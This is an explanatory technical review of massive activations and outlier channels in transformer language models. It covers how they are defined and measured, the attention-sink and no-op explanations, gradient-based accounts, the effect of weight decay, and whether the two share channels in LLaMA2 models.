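# Massive activations on single tokens and outlier channels across all tokens: does one cause explain both in language models?

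## What are massive activations and outlier channels?

Massive activations and outlier channels are two kinds of abnormally large numbers inside transformer language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. While processing text, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). Most of these numbers are small. A massive activation is a single enormous number in one token's list, usually that of the first token in the text. An outlier channel is a position in the list that holds a large number for nearly every token.

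Engineers care about both because large values interfere with quantization, which means storing or computing with numbers in few bits. Researchers also want to know whether the two share a cause. One well-known explanation, the no-op account, traces such values to the attention mechanism, whose parts sometimes have nothing useful to contribute but no direct way to contribute nothing. This account fits a huge value on one token fairly naturally, but it much less obviously fits a channel that is large on every token, and researchers have proposed other causes for those channels.

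### The table inside the model

A transformer holds its intermediate results in a table with one row per token and one column per channel. Researchers call this table the residual stream or the hidden state, and each entry an activation. Many papers call a channel a dimension, feature or neuron. LLaMA2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023 and used in much of this research, has 4,096 channels, so its table for a 1,000-token text has about four million activations.

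The model first fills the table by looking up a vector for each token, then runs it through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of an attention block, which carries information from row to row, and a feed-forward block, which works on every row separately. Neither block overwrites the table. Each computes an update and adds it. In the pre-norm layout, the usual one for large language models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step as

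$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(H_i)),$$

where $H_i$ is the table before block $i$ and $F_i$ is the block's computation. Normalization acts only on the copy that goes into the block. The table itself travels on unnormalized, and because blocks can only add to it, a huge value that one block writes will sit there until a later block writes its negative.

Two normalization operations are common. Both treat each row $x$, with its $d$ entries, on its own:

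$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} x_k^2}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the row, and $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the gain and bias of channel $j$. The model learns the gains and biases during training and applies the same ones to every token. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, and the Llama models use RMSNorm.

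RMSNorm's denominator depends on the whole row, so one large entry can shrink all the others. Take a row of 4,096 entries in which one is 2,600 and the rest are about 0.2. Its root mean square is about 41, so RMSNorm turns the 2,600 into 64 and each 0.2 into 0.005 before applying the gains. The block then receives a nearly fixed vector along a single channel, with almost no information about the token.

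Attention contains a normalization of its own. For the token at position $t$, an attention head (one of several units that work side by side in the block) computes a score $s_{tj}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $t$, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{\sum_{k \le t} \exp(s_{tk})}$$

The head then outputs an average of vectors derived from those tokens, weighted by $a_{tj}$. The weights are positive and sum to one, even when none of the available tokens is relevant. Much of the weight goes to the first token, the only one visible from every position. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *From Attention to Activation* that it receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. A token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. The no-op account starts from the constraint that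 the weights are positive and sum to one.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the single huge entries "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. By their definition, which they call loose, an activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude is 2,622 and the median is 0.2. In Mixtral-8x7B, the figures are 7,100 and 0.3.

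Massive activations are also rare. A short sentence fills about 40,000 entries of the table, and in LLaMA2-7B at most four of them are massive activations. These are all in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has two, both on the first token, whatever that token is. Their values barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

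Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B they are present in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. They persist because each block adds to the table instead of overwriting it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that one or two early blocks write the large values, and that the intermediate blocks add amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller to the same channels. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the large values by adding matching values of opposite sign.

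Most later models still have massive activations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, and 20 passed the test. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed because its peak of 7,968 is only about 574 times the median on that token, 13.9. Three Qwen3.5 models failed because their activations are small throughout; the largest value in the smallest of these models is 122. Gemma3-27B-it, by contrast, reaches about 700,000. The term "massive" covers values from a few hundred to several hundred thousand, so it indicates little about absolute size. These values all stand out from the others in their row and column.

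### Outlier channels

The most familiar criterion for outlier channels comes from *LLM.int8()*, in which Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tried to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic without loss of quality. They call a channel an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and on at least 6% of the tokens.

These thresholds come from engineering practice. Dettmers and colleagues chose 6.0 because the damage from 8-bit arithmetic stopped once they kept every channel with values that large in 16 bits. They set the other two thresholds so that the test would find exactly one outlier in their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. As a result, the test is lenient. The one channel that qualifies in the smallest GPT-2 is large on only 6% of tokens.

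The description fits bigger models much better. At 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values across the model, all in six channels. These channels contain outliers in every layer and on about 75% of tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the most common outlier has a median value of −58, while values in ordinary channels stay between about −3.5 and 3.5.

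The thresholds of 6 and 100 don't show that massive activations are extreme cases of outlier features, because they apply to different places in the model. Dettmers and colleagues measured the inputs to the attention projections and the first feed-forward matrix, most of which have already been normalized in a pre-norm model. Sun and colleagues measured the raw residual stream. They also distinguish the two by shape, describing a massive activation as a single number at a particular token and channel, and an outlier feature as a whole column.

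A sketch with invented numbers, roughly on the scale of LLaMA2-7B, shows one of each:

| Token | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Channel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 2,600 | −0.3 | 9.2 | 0.2 |
| river | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 8.7 | −0.1 |
| froze | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| last | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8.9 | −0.3 |
| night | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.1 |

The 2,600 in channel 2 is a massive activation, and the value below it in the same channel is ordinary. Channel 4 is an outlier channel because its values are large for every token, though all are far below 2,600. The sketch puts the two in separate channels for clarity, but in trained models they can occur in the same channel. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, Kaul and colleagues observed the same few channels standing out at every position, with the most extreme values on the first token.

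Channel 4 stays near 9 instead of swinging between −9 and 9, and there is some evidence for this pattern. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) followed channels through pretraining and found that outlier channels were shifted away from zero rather than more spread out. Dettmers and colleagues likewise found that almost all their outliers were either only positive or only negative. But in older models, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, describe channels that are far from zero and also vary more than the rest. Their most striking case is a channel in XLNet that averages 180 in the final layer, while all the other channels average about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

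### The names

Outlier channels have several names, partly because researchers kept finding them while studying something else. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) were studying how much of a model can be deleted, and they identified "outlier dimensions" from the learned parameters of LayerNorm rather than from activations. Timkey and van Schijndel were examining whether cosine similarity is a sound way to compare words. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) reused the name "outlier dimension" in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* for channels in the last layer, and stated that they did not mean massive activations.

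The newest name for outlier channels is "residual sinks". Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* because they think these channels do for RMSNorm what attention sinks do for softmax. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), who study both massive activations and outlier channels in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, prefer the plainer term "channel-wise outlier".

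| Name | Who uses it | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | Kovaleva and colleagues | LayerNorm gain and bias both at least 3 standard deviations from their means, in at least half of the layers (relaxed for some models) |
| Rogue dimension | Timkey and van Schijndel | One of the one to five channels that dominate similarity measures between tokens |
| Outlier feature | Dettmers and colleagues | Magnitude of at least 6.0 in 25% of layers and on 6% of tokens |
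| Channel-wise outlier | Raman and colleagues | Channel mean more than 4 standard deviations above the overall mean, with little variation inside the channel |
| Outlier dimension (last layer) | Macocco and colleagues | Median value among the most extreme 1% in the layer, hence extreme on at least half of the inputs |
| Residual sink | Qiu and colleagues | Fixed channel with persistently large values on most tokens |

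These six tests all concern columns, but they would not all pick out the same channels in a given model. For example, a channel that is large on a tenth of tokens could pass Dettmers and colleagues' test but would fail Macocco and colleagues' test.

Quantization researchers also use the terms "normal outliers" for large values found across all tokens and "massive outliers" for much larger values on a few tokens, as in *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion.

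Researchers still use these terms loosely. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (August 2026) distinguishes massive activations from channel-wise outlier features. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues define massive activations as a small number of channels with exceptionally large magnitudes. Their definition doesn't mention tokens, so as worded it would also cover outlier channels. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026) mentions the single token position, but supports its claim that massive activations obstruct low-precision computing by citing Dettmers and colleagues, whose evidence concerns outlier channels. When a paper reports having explained or removed "outliers", readers therefore have to check what the researchers measured to know which kind it means.

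### How to measure them, and how pooling hides the difference

Most studies summarize the whole table with a single number. A popular choice is kurtosis, which measures how far a few values dominate the rest. This literature uses two versions of kurtosis that behave very differently.

Kaul and colleagues compute it within each row. For token $t$, with $\mu_t$ the mean of its row,

$$\kappa_t = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (X_{t,j}-\mu_t)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (X_{t,j}-\mu_t)^2\right)^2}$$

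Normally distributed entries give a value of about 3, and a row with one entry far larger than the rest gives about $d$, the number of channels.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, pool over tokens first. They take the root mean square of each channel over all $n$ tokens and then ask how unequal the channels are:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t X_{t,j}^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Kurt}(X) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

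This version runs from 1, when all channels are equally large, up to $d$. He and colleagues also use a max-to-median ratio. For each token, they divide the largest magnitude by the median magnitude, then usually average over tokens. Chen and colleagues report the largest absolute value anywhere in the model instead of a ratio, because an 8-bit format has to accommodate that value.

If a text of 1,000 tokens contains one massive activation of 2,000, and the other entries in its channel are negligible, the channel's root mean square is $\sqrt{2000^2/1000}$, or about 63. A channel with a value of about 63 on every token has the same root mean square, so no calculation that uses only the pooled values can distinguish the two.

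The other measures do not share this blindness, though each has its own. Suppose the table has 4,096 channels and all its ordinary entries follow a standard normal distribution. The measures then come out roughly as follows:

| Measure | One entry of 2,000 | One channel at 63 on every token |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square of the channel | 63 | 63 |
| Kurtosis of the channels' root mean squares | 1,000 | 1,000 |
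| Per-token kurtosis, averaged over tokens | 7 | 1,000 |
| Max-to-median ratio, averaged over tokens | 9 | 94 |
| Plain maximum | 2,000 | 63 |

Averaged per-token kurtosis detects almost only outlier channels, because a massive activation affects just one token in a thousand. The kurtosis of the first token alone would be about 4,100 in the left-hand case, so reporting the first token separately from the others can reveal both kinds. The plain maximum is more sensitive to massive activations, but it doesn't show whether a value of 2,000 occurs once or on every token.

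When a massive activation falls on a single token, its effect on pooled measures also depends on text length. The same single value of 2,000 gives its channel a root mean square of 63 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 88 in one of 512, the length used in some of He and colleagues' training runs. Text length makes no difference for an outlier channel, because its values are large across all tokens. A drop in pooled kurtosis after a change to a model is therefore good evidence that large activations have disappeared, but weak evidence about whether they were massive activations or outlier channels.

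### One cause or two?

Kaul and colleagues argue directly for two causes. They grant that heavy attention to the first token could plausibly explain the extreme values on that token, but object that it does not explain large values at every other position. The opposing intuition is that the two kinds of extreme value, which sometimes appear in the same model, probably have one cause. Qiu and colleagues come closest to this position, since they hold that attention sinks and outlier channels both work through a normalization step to rescale everything else. But two features with a similar function could still have separate causes, one involving softmax and the other involving something else in the architecture or the training.

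Interventions can test whether massive activations and outlier channels share a cause better than definitions can. If attention heads with nothing to add cause both, then a model whose attention has another way to add nothing should have neither. If the two have separate causes, it should be possible to remove either phenomenon without removing the other.

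## How does a head that needs to do nothing produce a massive activation?

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) set out the no-op account in *Quantizable Transformers*. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from each token's normalized row: a query, a key and a value. The score $s_{tj}$ is the dot product of token $t$'s query and token $j$'s key, divided by a constant. The head averages the values using attention weights that must sum to one, but the values themselves can be small. The head can therefore add almost nothing by giving nearly all its weight to tokens whose values are close to zero.

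### The no-op argument

Bondarenko and colleagues found this pattern in BERT-base, a small model from 2018 that reads text in both directions. They examined the outputs of two late feed-forward blocks and counted any value more than six standard deviations from the mean as an outlier. The outliers fell in only a few channels, and more than 97% of them were on full stops, commas and the separator token that BERT places between segments of text. One attention head gave nearly all its weight to these same kinds of token, whose value vectors were small. On other inputs it gave them only part of its weight, so it updated some tokens and left others almost unchanged. Image transformers behaved similarly, with background patches in place of punctuation.

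The link to that particular head is loose. Bondarenko and colleagues chose it because its number matched the position of the busiest outlier channel, but every head reads all the channels through a learned matrix. What they had was a correlation, and they proposed a four-step argument to explain it:

1. To leave a token's row unchanged, a head gives nearly all its weight to a few tokens with little content, and training makes the values of those tokens small.
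2. Softmax gives every token a positive weight, which approaches zero only as the token's score falls further and further below the highest one. The head therefore needs a wide range of scores.
3. The scores come from normalized rows. For a wide range to survive normalization, an earlier feed-forward block has to write a very large value.
4. Since no weight reaches exactly zero, the gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes) doesn't reach zero either, and the outliers keep growing as training continues.

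A small calculation shows how wide the range has to be. Suppose one token's score exceeds the scores of $n$ other tokens by $\Delta$. The others then share a total weight of

$$\frac{n e^{-\Delta}}{1 + n e^{-\Delta}}.$$

With 1,000 other tokens, a logit gap of 11.5 leaves them 1% of the attention weight in total, and a gap of 16.1 leaves them 0.01%. So the gap must be large, but each further tenfold reduction in their weight requires adding only about 2.3 to it. The gradient through the softmax shrinks along with their weight, so the push towards larger outliers steadily weakens.

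The claim about normalization is harder to defend for pre-norm models. In the earlier example, RMSNorm reduced the row's one entry of 2,600 to 64, the maximum for any entry in a row of 4,096. But an entry of only 100 would become 63.5, so growing from 100 to 2,600 barely changes the large entry that the head receives. The growth does shrink the other normalized entries from about 0.13 to 0.005, which removes most of what is left of the token's own content. The no-op argument therefore gives a good reason for one channel to dominate the row of an attention sink, but a much weaker reason for values in the thousands.

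### How the value forms

Sun, Canziani, LeCun and Zhu worked out which computation inside the feed-forward block writes the large value in Llama and Qwen models, which Bondarenko and colleagues had not done. Their paper, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, appeared at ICML 2026 as *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers of two blocks each. Block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, writes the massive activations, and block 62 cancels them.

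In these models the feed-forward block computes

$$F(h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}h)\big),$$

where $h$ is a token's normalized row, the three $W$s are learned matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that nearly equals its input when the input is large and positive. For the tokens that acquire massive activations, the block works in roughly that range, so SiLU drops out. What remains is a product of two linear functions of $h$, and each output channel $k$ becomes a quadratic form, $h^\top S_k h$, with a symmetric matrix $S_k$ built from the weights.

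In most channels, no single direction dominates $S_k$. In the massive channels one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ far exceeds the others. If $u$ is the matching unit eigenvector and $\theta$ the angle between $h$ and $u$, then

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k (u^\top h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta,$$

because a normalized row has length $\sqrt{d}$ once the gains are folded into the weights. The block thus amplifies one direction, and does so quadratically. A token whose cosine with $u$ is 0.8 receives 64 times as much as one whose cosine is 0.1.

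The massive channels of a model share nearly the same $u$, which explains why they rise together and in fixed proportions. The four largest magnitudes that Sun and colleagues (2024) list for LLaMA2-7B support this. They are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the ratio of the first to the second (1.69) is almost the same as the ratio of the third to the fourth (1.68).

Two other groups found the same kind of event. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the first token through Qwen3-4B. It resembles the other tokens until layer 7, where the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block enlarges it along the channels with the biggest gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies it into a massive activation. Mao and colleagues narrow the trigger to a single input channel, fixed for each model, whose value must pass a threshold. Their description agrees with the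 quadratic one if $u$ lies mostly along that channel.

Once the value is in the residual stream, each later attention block reads it through RMSNorm. The tokens that carry massive activations then look almost identical, with cosine similarities close to 1, whatever words they stand for. Their keys are nearly identical too. If $C$ is the set of massive channels and $\tilde h$ the normalized row, the key is approximately

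$$k \approx \sum_{i\in C}\tilde h_i\, w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the row of the key matrix that belongs to channel $i$. A key in LLaMA2-7B has 128 dimensions, but the keys of these tokens usually occupy only one or two. Training can therefore treat the key as a constant and arrange the queries around it. In heads with a sink, ordinary queries lie closer to this constant key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In the remaining heads they don't, and attention follows the content of the text.

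The value vector of a sink token is nearly constant for the same reason. Sun and colleagues (2024) split the output of attention in LLaMA2-7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was almost the same for every token in the text and similar across texts. So the heads still add a roughly constant vector, which Sun and colleagues call an implicit bias. This vector is close to zero when the sink's value vector is small.

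### Why the first token and the delimiters

Almost any token will form a massive activation if it comes first. Sun, Canziani, LeCun and Zhu put every token in the vocabulary in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens formed one. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Most of the exceptions were characters from rarely used scripts, whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

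This happens because the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is therefore always 1, and the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map, which training can shape to turn nearly any embedding towards $u$. Other tokens receive a mixture of value vectors that changes with the text. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separates this effect from those of the special start token that often comes first and the encoding of position, which also set the first position apart. It identifies the unmixed value vector in early layers as a contributing cause of both sinks and massive activations, whichever token comes first.

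Full stops and line breaks also develop massive activations, but through a different process. Their embeddings point in almost the same direction as the learned gains of the early RMSNorm layers, so normalization leaves them unusually large. In many early heads, a delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before it. It therefore receives little from other tokens, much like a first token, and the same fixed map turns it towards $u$.

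This explains how these tokens trigger the amplifier. Sun and colleagues (2024) suggest that training settles on the first token because every later token can attend to it, and on delimiters because they have little meaning to lose. They also suggest that the massive activations appear only after a few layers because the model first has to pass on what meaning these tokens have. They did not test these suggestions.

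### Removing the values, and making them unnecessary

If massive activations act as constants, the model's performance should depend on their exact values but not on their variation. Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in LLaMA2-7B by changing its four massive activations only at the layer where they first appear and running the rest of the computation as usual. They measured perplexity, a score for prediction error (lower is better), and average accuracy on five question-answering tasks.

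| Model | Change | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the massive activations reduced the model's accuracy to 37%, which is no better than guessing on this mix of two-way and four-way questions. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages from 100 other texts changed almost nothing, so they carry almost no information about the particular text.

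These results show that a trained model depends on the constants, but not that a model has to develop them. They also don't isolate the effect of size, because setting a row's largest entries to zero completely changes the row's direction.

A training experiment comes closer to the cause. Sun and colleagues gave each attention head one additional key $k'$ and value $v'$, both learned directly as parameters:

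$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

A head with nothing to contribute can now put its attention weight on $k'$ instead of on a word. A standard GPT-2, a GPT-2 trained with an extra sink token in front of every text, and a GPT-2 trained with these explicit biases all reached the same performance, but only the model with explicit biases had no massive activations.

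A dedicated sink token gives the heads a place to put unneeded attention, but its key still has to be computed from the residual stream, through normalization and the key matrix. The learned $k'$ skips those steps. This fits the idea that massive activations exist to produce a constant key and value. However, the experiment used only a small GPT-2, and it removed the massive activations without showing that sinks depend on them.

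### Sinks without massive activations

Sun, Canziani, LeCun and Zhu tested that dependence at a larger scale. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time. For each model they report the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is the share of heads in which a single early token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. A selection of their results:

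| Change to the recipe | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Gate on each head, dependent on the token's current row | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
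| Gate on each head, independent of the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm to the output of each block, which limits how much the block can write into the residual stream. It cut the peak by a factor of seven and left the sink ratio almost unchanged. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately, so a huge entry can't suppress the rest of its row. It lowered the peak to 153, but the model had more sinks than before. The model still used the first token as a fixed reference point, but created that reference in another way.

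Heads can form sinks without massive activations, so the no-op argument's step from extreme scores to extreme activations doesn't hold in general. A weaker version still holds. In an ordinary pre-norm model, a massive activation is an effective way to build a sink, and training usually produces one. Two studies of trained models fit this reading. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* traces sinks to massive activations in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. In the same study, holding the three largest channels at zero or at their median affected attention differently depending on the architecture.

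The results with gates support the other half of the no-op account, which concerns sinks. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so a head can output almost nothing without needing a sink. When the gate depended on the token's current row, both sinks and massive activations almost disappeared. Most of the sinks remained when the gate had a fixed setting, which couldn't switch a head off for some tokens and on for others. Sun, Canziani, LeCun and Zhu conclude that sinks serve as an improvised gate, and that they mainly help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter.

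The quadratic amplifier isn't essential either. With linear feed-forward blocks, which lack it, a large value still built up, but gradually over many layers, and it reached only 688. In a model made of attention blocks alone, the value reached 637.

The last two rows of the table fit poorly with the original no-op account. Bondarenko and colleagues expected outliers to grow with longer training, but doubling the training data halved the peak activation while the sink ratio rose. When only predictions from position 1,024 onwards counted towards the training loss, the largest activation grew tenfold while most sinks disappeared. This second result needs caution because the sink ratio was measured on sequences of 64 tokens, and the modified model was never trained directly on predictions at such early positions. Its heads may well form sinks at later positions, which the ratio doesn't cover.

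### Gradients at the sink

If the forward computation hardly benefits from growth beyond 100 or so, the reason for values in the thousands may lie in training. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) make this case in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*. During training, gradients flow backwards along the same connections that carry information forwards. If $y_t$ is a head's output at position $t$ and $v_s$ the value vector at position $s$, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$ is

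$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,\nabla_{y_t}\mathcal L.$$

A token that receives attention from hundreds of later tokens also collects their gradients, scaled by the same attention weights. Chen, Lin and Yao measured gradients at the attention input in several open models and in models they trained themselves. The gradient on the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions.

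RMSNorm can counteract the pile-up of gradient that the sink creates. It divides by the root mean square of the row in the forward pass, so in the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by at most $\max_j|\gamma_j|/\mathrm{rms}(x)$. With the same gains, a row whose root mean square is 41 instead of 0.2 passes on about 200 times less gradient. On this view, the sink forms first in training, and the massive activation develops in response and protects the earlier layers from the pile-up.

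This predicts that relieving the gradient in some other way should shrink the massive activations and leave the sinks. To test it, Chen, Lin and Yao rescaled each value vector:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

Each head learns its own constant $C$. Large value vectors pass almost unchanged, while small ones, such as those of sink tokens, shrink and transmit much less gradient. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical gradient ratio at the first token fell from about 40 to 5.6. Massive activations shrank considerably, but the sinks remained. The same happened in a model with a billion parameters.

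Because rescaling also alters the forward computation, they trained another 300-million-parameter model in which only the backward pass changed. The result was similar. This experiment is the most informative in the paper because the model's heads computed their outputs by the ordinary formula, with the same softmax, and still had no direct way to contribute nothing. If that alone caused massive activations, they should have grown as usual.

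All the models in the training experiments are small, dense and similar to Llama, and Chen, Lin and Yao do not rule out effects of the data, the optimizer or numerical precision. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating lowers attention concentration, gradients on the value path and massive activations together in Pythia-410M, but both the gradient account and the no-op account predict this drop. The 7B model whose largest activation reached 38,470 could further separate the two accounts. If its heads really have few sinks at every position, it has a very large activation but little sink-induced gradient for that activation to regulate.

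### What sets the size

The gradient account explains why values would be large, but not what limits them. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos examine weight decay as a possible limit. Weight decay is a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They trained a 51-million-parameter model under different amounts of decay, and its largest activation rose, peaked and then declined. The height of the peak was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ here is the strength of the decay, so cutting the decay to a quarter roughly doubles the peak. With no decay, the value was still rising when the run ended.

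Removing weight decay from the 7B model raised the peak activation from 3,818 to 12,275, and less decay also meant larger activations in the small model. In the proposed mechanism, the optimizer enlarges the weights that write the massive channel while weight decay shrinks them, and the activation peaks when the two effects are equal. Weight decay therefore drives the end of the growth, which reconciles the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth" in the paper's subtitle with the 7B result. The decline after the peak may also explain why the 7B model trained on twice as much data had a smaller peak, though nobody has shown this directly.

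The balance doesn't explain the decline itself. While the largest activation was falling, the weights that write it kept growing slightly, and the authors could not establish why the same weights began producing a smaller one. Their clearest causal test also concerns the typical activation, not the massive one. When they resumed training from near the peak without weight decay, the median magnitude kept rising. With weight decay and a constant learning rate, it fell by 11%, while the massive activation levelled off.

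The same study supports part of the gradient account. Removing large channels one at a time changed the gradient reaching the sink token in inverse proportion to the root mean square of that token's whole row, as the theory predicts. No single channel had a special effect on the gradient. In the small model, removing the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5%.

Chance partly determines which channels hold the largest values. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed had no overlap among their three largest channels. Within a run, the final top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Smaller channels then faded, and the top three's share of the squared length of the sink token's row grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. Long training is therefore part of the reason a few channels stand out so sharply in finished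 models. Most of the perturbation experiments used the 51-million-parameter model, which never reached that stage.

### Limits on mixing, and a protected stream

Other research examines why a model benefits from heads that do nothing. Each attention block mixes information from different tokens, and too much mixing over many layers can make the tokens hard to tell apart. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, another ICML 2026 paper, argues that sinks and massive activations both limit mixing. Sinks reduce it among ordinary tokens, because attention that goes to the sink can't go to them, while massive activations reduce it between the sink and ordinary tokens.

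Without a massive activation, every token that attends heavily to the first word would also pick up some of its meaning. The normalization arithmetic suggests that a massive activation prevents this, because RMSNorm then erases nearly all of that meaning before the head computes a value. Consistent with this, the paper reports that in models whose massive activations had been completely suppressed, attention sinks returned once the sink token's value vector was removed. Attention can evidently concentrate on a token without a massive activation, provided the token adds nothing to the head's output. This explanation complements the no-op account by giving the massive activation a purpose.

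*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests whether massive activations arise only because the residual stream serves both as working memory and as the place from which the model reads its final prediction. If so, separating the two roles should remove them. Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters that have two streams, one that blocks can write to and erase, and a protected one that they can only add to. By the end of training, the model reads its prediction from the protected stream alone.

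The large values reappeared in the protected stream. In the 290-million-parameter model, the largest channel there had an average magnitude 7.0 times that of the median channel, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. It was also more concentrated on the first token, and a stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream concentrated it further. Vemula takes this as evidence that the feature has a function, but does not claim to know what it is, and notes that each configuration was trained only once.

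But Vemula's measurements raise doubts about which feature returned. The concentration figure is a channel's magnitude on the first token divided by its average over all tokens. A massive activation confined to the first token would give a figure close to the number of tokens in the text. The standard model scored 1.01, so its largest channel was about as large on the other tokens as on the first, which is the profile of an outlier channel. The protected stream scored 3.36, or 4.69 with the stronger penalty, which still leaves most of the channel's total magnitude on other tokens in any text of ordinary length. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a column of large values returns, with larger values on the first token, than that a massive activation does.

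## Do the two occur in the same channels of trained models?

Massive activations and outlier channels share channels in some models but not in others. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, none of the channels with massive activations is an outlier channel by the usual test. In GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, at least one channel is large on most tokens and far larger on the first token. Some of this variation is real, but some comes from how researchers define the two and where in the model they measure them.

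### The direct test

Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two sets of channels in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They identified outlier channels using Dettmers and colleagues' criterion (a magnitude above 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens), and kept only channels that met it in more than 90 of 100 texts. This gave 10 outlier channels in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model. None of them was among the channels with massive activations, which are 1415 and 2533 in the 7B model and 2100 and 4743 in the 13B model.

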